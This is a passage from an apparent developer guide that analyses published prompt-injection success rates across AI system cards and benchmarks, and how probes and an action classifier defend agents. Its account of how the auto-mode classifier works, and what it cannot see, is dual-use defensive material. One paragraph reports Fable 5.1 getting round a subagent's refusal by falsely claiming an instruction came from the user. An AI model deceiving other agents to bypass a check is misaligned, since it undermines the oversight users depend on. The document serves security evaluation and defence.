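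The 9.26% therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. The 369 direct answers are better evidence about Fable 5.1, but they are too few to show that it is immune. By the same reasoning as for the 6,000 failed emails, zero successes in 369 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

Fallbacks made much less difference on the competition benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered in 1,653 runs and one attack succeeded, while Fable 5.1 answered in 5,471 and four succeeded. In total, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%.

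The same breakdown for the older Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with its published single-attempt rate of 0.6%. Anthropic gives a success rate of 1.13% when the fallback answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did, so any mixture of the two must be above 1.1%. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy with the 0.6% figure. It could come from weighting, since an average over all runs can differ from an average over scenarios if some scenarios have many more attacks than others. Before using such a figure in a calculation, a developer should ask the provider which average it is.

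### Anthropic's browser environments

For products that work in a web browser, Anthropic built its own test with 110 environments that it keeps out of training. It says the attacks come from professional red teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The attacks reach the model through page text or screenshots. Anthropic developed them against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models, with 10 attempts per environment.

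This test has the clearest definition of success in the card, because a program inside each environment checks whether the injection worked. Anthropic also chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack. On the open web, an agent might never visit the attacker's page, so the rate measures only how often attacks succeed once the model encounters them. The same applies to the email assistant, though an attacker can easily reach it by sending a message.

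Prompt injection succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%), across 10 environments. Fallback models answered in 21 of the 29. Anthropic ran this test inside its Claude Cowork product with the protections switched off, a configuration no Cowork customer can use. The rate therefore doesn't reflect the risk to Cowork's users, but it is useful to developers building other applications on the same model.

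Headlines are often based on the protected figure instead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on a test in Anthropic's own software, where no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In the September test, without safeguards, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against the same model.

| Test in Anthropic's September card | Who attacks | Size | What counts as success |
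|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Competition participants, whose attacks Gray Swan replays | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | The harmful action that the attack aims at |
| Shade | An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios, 200 attempts each | The model follows the injected instruction |
| Browser environments | Red teamers, whose attacks Anthropic developed against Opus 4.7 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | A program in the environment confirms it |

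### GPT-Red and Google's automated attackers

OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing, and rewarded it for the attacks it found. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks, which reached the model through tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

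For Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct rate. The firm with the email assistant needs the indirect rate, because its users are not the people attacking it. The direct rate is more useful to a company that runs a public chatbot without tools or outside documents.

OpenAI's percentages are the average share of attack attempts that succeeded across its own test environments. An average of 3.77% could come from similar rates in every environment or from a few environments where most attacks work. A scenario count, like the one Anthropic publishes beside each rate, helps readers tell which.

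Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a different way of measuring susceptibility. Automated attackers first refine an injection until it is as strong as they can make it. Testers then measure how often it works across a varied set of conversation histories that the attackers haven't seen. The injection succeeds only if it extracts sensitive information about the user from the conversation, which is harder than provoking some kind of bad behaviour.

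One of Google's attack methods, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), needs no knowledge of how the model works. It generates injections, tries them on the target, discards the weak ones and develops the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The underlying research is in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

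The rates of 53.6% and 3.77% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Google's testers discard drafts while building the attack and start counting only once they have a finished injection. A test that counts every attempt from the beginning includes those early failures. Although both models are now old, the Gemini result is more relevant to the firm than many newer figures because the email scenario is close to the firm's own product.

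### Why rates per attempt and per scenario differ

In the earlier example with 20 invented scenarios, the same successes gave a rate of 3% when counted by attempt and 20% when counted by scenario. The gap is often much wider in real system cards because attackers get more attempts at each scenario. In coding tests of Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on, meaning that the model reasoned before it acted, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts, or about 24 of 8,000. Those successes occurred in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%.

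The rate per attempt only loosely limits the rate per scenario, which would have been 2.5% if all 24 successes had fallen in one scenario and 60% if each had fallen in a different one.

The choice of measure can even change which of two models ranks better. In Shade's computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 succeeded against Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempt. But Fable 5.1's two failures were in different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's were in the same one, so Opus 5 did better by scenario. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which seems right with so few successful attacks.

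Per-scenario success rates from different tests aren't comparable unless the attacker had the same number of attempts at each scenario. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and in 10 of 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts at each. With 190 more attempts at each browser scenario, attacks might also have succeeded in some of the other 100.

Which rate matters more depends on how the attacker chooses targets. Someone who wants one executive's contracts can keep emailing that person, so the rate of success within many attempts is more relevant. For a criminal who sends one message to everybody, the rate per attempt is the better guide. At a rate of 0.1%, an injection sent to 1,000 mailboxes would succeed once on average.

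That average could be misleading if all 1,000 mailboxes belong to customers of the same assistant. These customers share a model, a harness and standing instructions, so a message that works against one will probably work against many. Most such campaigns would fail completely, but occasionally one would cause hundreds of customers to lose data at once.

### What 15 attempts add

Attempts in a test can share weaknesses in the same way. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

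1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The first-quarter version of the competition benchmark, which Anthropic used in its July 2026 card for Opus 5, gives a good example. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 3.1% of single attempts. Independent attempts at that rate would give

1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 0.38

or 38% within 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0%, a little over half of that.

The difference means that the successes are concentrated in some scenarios, while others hold however often the attacker tries. Suppose, for simplicity, that 22% of the scenarios are weak, that each attempt on a weak one succeeds 14% of the time, and that the rest never fail. The success rate for single attempts is then 0.22 × 0.14, or about 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker breaks a weak scenario about 90% of the time, which amounts to roughly 20% of all scenarios. Both results match the published figures. Real scenarios must vary more gradually,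 but for a developer the 20.0% could mean that a minority of scenarios are likely to fail under repeated attempts while most hold.

In the simple case above, a patient attacker would almost certainly break about a fifth of the applications, and the others would be safe from these attacks. No application has a one-in-five risk, though that is a natural way to read 20.0%. The firm can't tell from the published number which group its email assistant is in.

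The bunching is easier to see with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

| Attempts on Opus 4.5 | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
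| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two columns are still close after ten attempts. If attempts were independent, almost nothing would survive a hundred of them, but more than a third did. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern on one surface, where the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

For Fable 5.1, a success rate of 0.07% per attempt gives a predicted rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, and Gray Swan measured 1.0%. This match isn't good evidence that attempts are independent, because five successes are too few to reveal a pattern. When successes are this rare, the rate within 15 attempts is close to 15 times the single-attempt rate unless attacks succeed very often in the few weak scenarios.

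Developers should therefore not use the formula to extend a published figure to more attempts than the provider tested. For Opus 4.5, it would have overstated the risk at 100 attempts by 36 percentage points. It could also understate the risk for a developer whose application resembles one of the weak scenarios, because the starting *p* would be far too low.

### Coding, computer use, browsing and tool use

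A single overall rate hides large differences between kinds of work. These are Anthropic's September figures for models with thinking on and no protections specific to prompt injection. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | Coding (Shade) | Computer use (Shade) | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 |
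| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 2.50%, 6 of 14 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 |

No model comes first in every column. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browsing, but in computer use its rate per attempt was more than ten times that of Opus 5, so a firm choosing a model to operate desktop software can't rely on the coding column. The coding column also mixes models, because Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the requests meant for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 57% of those meant for Opus 5, and none of those meant for Sonnet 5.

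The kind of work most vulnerable to prompt injection also varies between tests. On the competition benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of tool-use cases. Against Shade, the model did far worse in coding than in computer use, partly because the fallback to Opus 4.8 was much more frequent in Shade's coding test. The attackers also differed, since Shade had trained on its coding scenarios, while the competition's attacks came from people who had been working against other models. Even with the same attacker, a coding result describes the particular set of tasks tested. A stronger version of Shade raised the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 to 56.87% on the same 40 coding scenarios.

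Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In computer use, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking on and 3.57% with thinking off, about 20 times as often. In coding the difference was small, and attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded less often without thinking (0.15%) than with it (0.3%). A developer who turns thinking off to save money or time should look for the figures measured without it. Anthropic's earlier cards are unreliable for this comparison because some runs labelled "without thinking" had used it, as Gray Swan later found.

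The competition benchmark category closest to the email assistant is tool use, where Fable 5.1 gets its best result. That is encouraging about its resistance to known attacks. But neither Shade nor the browser test covers an assistant that reads mail and sends replies through tools, so the September card has no figure for such an assistant against an attacker who trained on the task.

### Comparing figures from different providers

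OpenAI reports its results for GPT-6 Astra as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. Astra scored 99.79% on OpenAI's own indirect injection test, an attack success rate of 0.21% per attempt. That rate isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1% or Opus 5's 0.4%, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks.

The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't be more than 15 times the average chance in one, however the successes are bunched. On the competition benchmark, attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, so the average success rate for a single attempt was at least 8.5 ÷ 15, or about 0.57%. That is nearly three times the rate on OpenAI's test.

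OpenAI's number could still be correct. When a provider trains its model on attacks found by its own automated attacker, as OpenAI did for the Atlas browser, the in-house rate should fall faster than the rate against outsiders. The competition benchmark is better for comparing Astra with a Claude model because both faced the same attacks. The in-house figures are mainly useful for following one provider's progress over time.

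Susceptibility figures should also come from the same version of the benchmark to be compared. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September one, so Sol's 20.0% from the first-quarter version isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%.

### Who publishes what, and how recent it is

In spring 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic was the only developer publishing numbers detailed enough to serve as a security metric. OpenAI's August update narrowed the gap by giving separate rates for direct and indirect attacks. The two companies still present their results differently.

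| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main in-house measure | Attack success rate | Attack success rate for GPT-5.6, robustness for GPT-6 Astra |
| Counted by | Attempt and scenario | Attempt |
| Divided by | Coding, computer use and browsing | Direct and indirect attacks |
| Outside attacker | Gray Swan's benchmark and Shade | Gray Swan's benchmark, in tests that Anthropic publishes |

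The most useful part of Anthropic's format for developers is that it pairs attempts with scenarios, so they can see bunching without any calculation. OpenAI's format separates direct from indirect attacks, which helps developers whose applications face both.

These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card with the results above. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model's card has its own section on prompt injection. A firm that plans to use Fable 5.2 should take its figures from that section. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

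Announcements tend to give the direction of a change but not its size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Budget models are worth checking separately because firms often choose them for high-volume jobs, such as sorting mail, where the model reads a lot of untrusted content.

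Google's results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are too old to support a decision about Gemini 4. For Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder, the firm should look in the release documents for a success rate for indirect attacks, reported with the number of attempts. If it finds only a general assurance, it can ask the provider for the figure or look for the model's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, which may appear in a competitor's model card. If neither provides a rate, the firm should keep the inventory's assumption that the model follows injected instructions.

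## Why a published figure may not hold for your application

A model's published attack success rate may not apply to a firm's own product. Between 24 July and 1 September 2026, Anthropic published three rates for Opus 5 in coding: 0.56%, 2.68% and 90.93%. Each is the share of attempts that succeeded across 40 scenarios, with thinking on and no protection specific to prompt injection. The first two seem to come from the same attacker, but by September the testers had begun counting answers from a fallback model. The third comes from a stronger attacker.

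### A longer-trained attacker

Both September figures come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. For the higher one, Gray Swan trained Shade longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The percentages are shares of attempts.

| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Scenarios with a success, stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
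| Sonnet 5, thinking off | 0.15% | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking on | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 3.61% | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking on | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking on | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

With thinking on, the rate rose about 65-fold for Sonnet 5, 34-fold for Opus 5 and sixfold for Fable 5.1. Because the increases differ so much between models, a developer can't adjust an old figure for better attackers by multiplying it by a standard factor.

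The ranking also changed. With thinking on, Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the older attacker and the highest against the stronger one. When the model came out in July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The competition benchmark supported his claim at the time, although Sonnet 5 already had lower rates in coding and browsing.

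Anthropic says the stronger Shade attacker reflects a "highly permissive threat model" because Gray Swan optimised it on the test scenarios, an advantage the company doesn't expect real attackers to have. It still considers the result a useful stress test and plans to make this attacker its main coding benchmark.

The 90.93% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker with a single try would have succeeded about nine times in ten on average. Anthropic's general point about Shade, that repeated attempts risk detection, is therefore little reason to discount the figure.

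Anthropic's reply therefore depends on how much of Shade's success would carry over to an application it was not trained on. Anthropic gives no result for the stronger attacker on scenarios outside its training set, the figure a developer would most want. Without it, 90.93% is best read as how often attacks can succeed when the attacker knows the application well.

Some attackers know the application well. For example, anyone can install a popular coding agent and practise attacking it, so its developer should take the high figure seriously.

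Shade runs unchanged on the newest models, while a real attacker can buy access to a model and adapt to it, so in this respect the test gives the attacker less opportunity than real life does. Anthropic used to report a live bug bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly. In July it was still setting up a bounty for Opus 5, and the September card includes no bounty result.

### Answers from a weaker model

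The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% has a different cause. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so the September results include answers from the fallback models those classifiers trigger. In the older Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate was the same in both cards.

The effect is larger for Fable 5. This is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards around it, and in June Anthropic applied Mythos 5's results on attacks against agents to Fable 5 "by extension". That turned out to be unsafe for coding:

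| Model and card | Share of Shade's coding attempts that succeeded | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, July | 0.45% | Mythos 5 |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, September | 9.70% | Opus 4.8, for 99% of valid responses |

Fable 5's attack success rate is close to that of the model that actually answered. The same is true of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

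Against the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was among them. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 64% suggests that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which by the earlier calculation is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.1%.

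The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those 2,826 requests aren't a random sample of Shade's attacks. If the classifier diverted the most dangerous ones, Fable 5.1 was tested on an easier set than Opus 4.8 was.

Anthropic reports successful attacks on Opus 5 itself, so fallbacks to Opus 4.8 can't account for the whole result. Anthropic doesn't give the share of Opus 5 attempts that fell back in the stronger test. If it was 57% again, at least 79% of the attempts that reached Opus 5 must have succeeded, even if every attack on Opus 4.8 worked.

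The browser test shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, about 121 fell back to Opus 4.8, and 20 of those (roughly 17%) succeeded. About 920 stayed with Fable 5.1, and 8 of those (0.9%) succeeded. But on the competition benchmark, Opus 4.8 resisted the replayed attacks about as well as Fable 5.1 did. Apparently, a fallback model that resists known attacks well enough can still do much worse against a trained attacker.

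To use any of these rates, a developer needs to know how often the application's requests fall back. On the competition benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% in computer use and tool use. For the earlier Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports fallback rates that varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered them.

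An assistant that handles office mail should rarely set off cybersecurity and biology classifiers, so the fallback rates from Fable 5.1's coding tests are probably too high for it. A tool that sorts security alerts would set them off more often, so the same rates are probably too low for it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the coding tasks or the injected text set off the classifier in its tests, so a fallback rate measured on ordinary mail might not hold during an attack. If the provider's responses identify the model that answered, the harness should log it.

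### A new version of the same benchmark

Gray Swan updates its competition benchmark as new attacks come in. The version in Anthropic's July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Between the two versions, the attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% against Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic had also switched fallbacks on for Opus 5, so its rate reflects both the fallbacks and the added attacks and scenarios. The fallbacks probably contributed little, since they didn't raise the rate for either Fable model on this benchmark. Sol doesn't use Anthropic's fallbacks, and its rate still rose by about a third. Most likely, the rates for Opus 5 and Sol rose because the added attacks and scenarios were harder for both models.

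Comparisons between models also depend on the version. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker was 10 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. In the September figures, the ratio is less than 6. Opus 5 still did far better, but a purchasing decision based on the tenfold difference would have relied on results from one particular set of attacks.

An update can also push the numbers down. Anthropic's browser test had 129 environments in July and 110 in September, and every model that appears in both cards improved:

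| Model | July, share of attempts | September, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.28% |
| Mythos 5 in July, Fable 5 in September | 29.7% | 6.04% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. Someone who simply compared the two cards would conclude that Opus 5 had become almost twice as safe in browsing and nearly five times as vulnerable in coding, although no new version had been released.

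Old benchmarks can also stop being informative. Anthropic retired one called Agent Red Teaming because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A near-perfect score on it is little help in predicting how a model will do on a newer test, so a developer who sees one in a sales presentation should ask for results from a more recent benchmark.

### Settings that differ from the label

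Gray Swan later found that Opus 5 had been thinking in both conditions of a July computer-use test that seemed to show thinking made almost no difference. Shade had succeeded in 0.54% of attempts with thinking on and 0.39% with it supposedly off. The test runs had left the thinking parameter unset, and the default in Anthropic's API had changed so that the latest models would think unless a request explicitly told them not to.

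With the setting corrected, the September rate without thinking was 3.57%. Fallbacks had been added in the meantime, but they are unlikely to explain the increase, because the rate with thinking on fell. A developer who read the July card and turned thinking off to save money would have relied on a figure about one-ninth of the corrected rate.

The error sometimes made a model look worse. After the correction, Sonnet 5's "without thinking" rate fell from 6.04% to 4.86% in computer use and from 0.29% to 0.15% in coding. Thinking also doesn't always help. Against the stronger Shade, it roughly halved the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it for Opus 5.

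A developer can make Gray Swan's mistake in an ordinary application. If the harness leaves a setting at its default, a new model version may change that setting even though the code stays the same. The remedy is to set thinking explicitly in the harness, record the value beside the published rate, and recheck both at every upgrade.

Some configurations have no published rate. Anthropic ran its September browser test only with thinking on and effort set to high. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a task. A firm that runs the same model at low effort to save money would be guessing that the result applies.

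### Models that attackers had already practised on

Models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions score worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic's July chart still included one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its result wasn't directly comparable. By September Anthropic had dropped all such models, which also let it report on the nine new scenarios.

A ranking can leave out models that attackers did not target, but developers also want to predict how often attacks will succeed after release. Attackers have good reason to tailor their attacks to a widely used model. A low attack success rate for an untargeted model partly reflects the fact that nobody had yet done this, so the rate could rise after release. The published figure for a targeted model already includes the effect of some tailored attacks.

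The same caution applies to Shade and the browser test, where newer models faced attacks designed for their predecessors. It is hard to tell how much of the newer models' improvement would remain against attacks designed for them.

### What a system card cannot cover

Even if a test is run perfectly, its results come from the tester's application. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, with Cowork's tools and instructions. The firm's assistant has different tools, and its standing instructions may tell the model to act on routine requests in emails, which would make an injected request look more like normal work.

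Where the harness places text may also matter. Some applications paste an email into the user's message, while others return it as a tool result. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. An application that pastes text could therefore respond differently to an injection after an upgrade, even if the developer changed nothing else.

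A published rate may also not hold across languages. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and its July card combined all tested languages in some of its results on harmful requests. Neither the July card nor the September one breaks down prompt injection results by language. A firm whose customers write in Portuguese or Thai therefore cannot tell whether the rate for their mail would be higher or lower than the published one.

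The cards also give no separate rates for most types of content, including the spreadsheets, scanned invoices and calendar invitations that the firm's assistant reads.

The risk also depends on the length of the task. The browser rate covers only cases where the model encounters an attack. If that happened in one browsing task in 1,000, Fable 5.1's rate of 2.64% per attempt would mean about one successful injection in 38,000 tasks. An agent that visits hundreds of pages in one task is more likely to encounter an attack and has more steps left afterwards in which to do damage.

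Anthropic doesn't break down its injection results by task length. It says that its automated behavioural audit, a separate test of the model's conduct, has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of set-ups with several agents. Many firms now hope to use agents in those conditions.

Using several agents together adds another problem, because one agent's output becomes another's input. In a rare case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a subagent refused to post a code review because the request had come from another agent rather than the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it that the instruction came from the user personally. An automatic check blocked the command. This case involved no injection, but it shows that a model may have written text that is presented as the user's, and that model could have just read a stranger's email.

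Finally, a success rate counts every successful attack equally. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. In the firm's application, the same number of successes could result in a few spoiled summaries or a few stolen contracts, depending on the paths in its inventory.

### The direction of each error

Some of these differences make a published figure too high for a given application, and others make it too low.

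| Difference | The figure is probably too high if | The figure is probably too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The attacker trained on the test scenarios, and outsiders can't study your application | The test replayed known attacks, and outsiders can practise on your application |
| Fallback model | A weaker model answered much of the test but would rarely answer your requests | The test had no fallbacks, and a weaker model would answer many of your requests |
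| Benchmark version | A later version shows lower rates for the same model and settings | Testers have since added attacks that work better |
| Settings | You use a setting that resists attacks better than the one tested | You turn off thinking where it helps the model resist |
| Selection | Competitors had tailored their attacks to your model | Nobody had yet tailored attacks to your model |
| Exposure | The test always presented an attack, and your application seldom meets one | You read the figure as a rate per task, and each task takes in many pieces of untrusted content |
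| Tools, prompts, language and content | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test |

A developer can't assume these errors cancel out. For an email assistant built on Fable 5.1, the closest published result is 0.0% within 15 attempts, from the tool-use part of the competition benchmark. That is probably too low for a determined attacker, because the attacks were fixed. The 56.87% from the stronger coding test is probably far too high, because Opus 4.8 gave all the answers that failed and Shade had practised on the scenarios. The developer can narrow that range only by testing their own assistant. Until then, designing for a rate well above zero is safer.

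## What provider mitigations do and whether your application gets them

Most of the rates so far are for models running without protections against prompt injection. Those protections can lower the rates considerably. In a browser test that Anthropic reported in July 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts when the model ran alone and in 0.08% with auto mode, which combines two of Anthropic's safeguards. Whether the firm with the email assistant can rely on the lower rate depends on where each mitigation runs. Some are part of the model and are present wherever it is used, while others are software that the provider runs around its own products.

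### Training the model to resist

Providers train models to give text more or less authority depending on its source. OpenAI researchers published a method for this, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks the developer's standing instructions highest, then the user's request, then tool results. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, such as a web page that tells the model to do something the user never asked for, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task.

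This helps only if the harness labels each piece of text correctly, so the firm should return emails as tool results rather than paste them into the user's message. Even with correct labels, the style of a text can influence the model more than its role label does.

Adversarial training uses attacks that have already worked. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI runs an automated attacker against its Atlas browser to find injections that unfold over long, multi-step tasks, then trains updated agent models to resist them. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the agent, but those improvements stay with the browser. A developer who calls an OpenAI model through the API shouldn't assume it is the version retrained for Atlas.

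The effect of training is hard to isolate because providers don't publish results for the same model with and without it. OpenAI says most known attempts to make ChatGPT send private information to a third party fail because its safety training leads the agent to refuse, but OpenAI doesn't give a rate. Comparing successive models gives a rough idea of the effect. In the July browser test, without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, about a ninth of the rate for Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be because Anthropic's attacks suited the older model better.

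### Probes on what the model reads

An injection probe checks tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the probe in Claude Code, its coding agent. The probe runs on Anthropic's servers and scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools. When it flags something, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The model still reads the injection and decides what to do.

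In the September card, Anthropic tested probes against the stronger version of Shade, the automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded with probes on | Reduction compared with no probes | Scenarios with a success, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking on | 12.80% | 77% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking on | 34.09% | 61% | 39 of 40 |
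| Opus 5, thinking on | 18.21% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 17.00% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 15.76% | 19% | 35 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking off | 37.51% | 7% | 40 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts by four-fifths, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in every scenario. Probes therefore help most against an attacker who gets only one or two tries or gives up early.

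The reduction also varied widely between models. Opus 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 in this test without probes, but the two were nearly level with probes and thinking on. A developer who knows probes will be running could therefore choose a different model than a developer who looks only at the unprotected rates.

The older version of Shade was easier to stop. With thinking on, probes cut its success rate from 2.68% to 0.39% against Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 2.05% against Fable 5.1. For Sonnet 5 with thinking off, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, but that is only about four more successes in 8,000 attempts and is probably noise.

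In computer use, probes usually made less difference. They cut the rate from 2.50% to 1.93% for Fable 5 and left it unchanged for Fable 5.1, which had only two failures without them. Sonnet 5 with thinking off was an exception; its rate fell from 4.86% to 1.04%. Older results were much worse. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers using up to 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time against Opus 4.6 in computer use, even with safeguards on.

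OpenAI says this kind of defence, "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies inputs as malicious or normal, usually doesn't catch fully developed attacks. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, written to look like routine office correspondence. In testing with one user request, the attack worked 50% of the time. OpenAI argues that spotting such an email is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

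A probe can still be worth having, since in Anthropic's figures it stopped most of the attacks that an automated attacker would otherwise have landed against three of the four models. But those figures come from coding tasks. An email assistant receives far more text that legitimately asks someone to do something, so attacks are harder for a probe to distinguish from ordinary mail.

### Auto mode and its check on tool calls

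An action classifier judges a proposed tool call and can block it. Claude Code used to ask the user for approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of those requests. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, which ran on Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic described. A tool call passes through these steps:

1. If the tool can only read, or the user has already allowed that specific kind of action, the call goes ahead.
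2. If the call edits a file inside the project folder, it also goes ahead, because the user can review and reverse the change later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the call, the classifier looks again, this time reasoning about it, and may let it through.
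5. If the classifier blocks the call, the model receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. An injection on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't send it justifications for a tool call. In the email assistant, a similar classifier would receive the user's request for a summary and a few brief replies, followed by a tool call sending a contract to a stranger. It could block that call without reading the stranger's email.

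With this design, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the assistant fills in a bank account number, the call looks the same whether the number came from a supplier's real invoice or a forged one.

Developers who copy the design should also close a gap in the second step by sending the classifier any edits to files that the harness later loads as settings or instructions, as in the Kiro case.

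Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of tool calls:

| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets about three times as many dangerous actions through. That tradeoff makes sense for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in a session. The email assistant sends far fewer messages, and each one can do more harm, so the firm might prefer something closer to the strict first pass.

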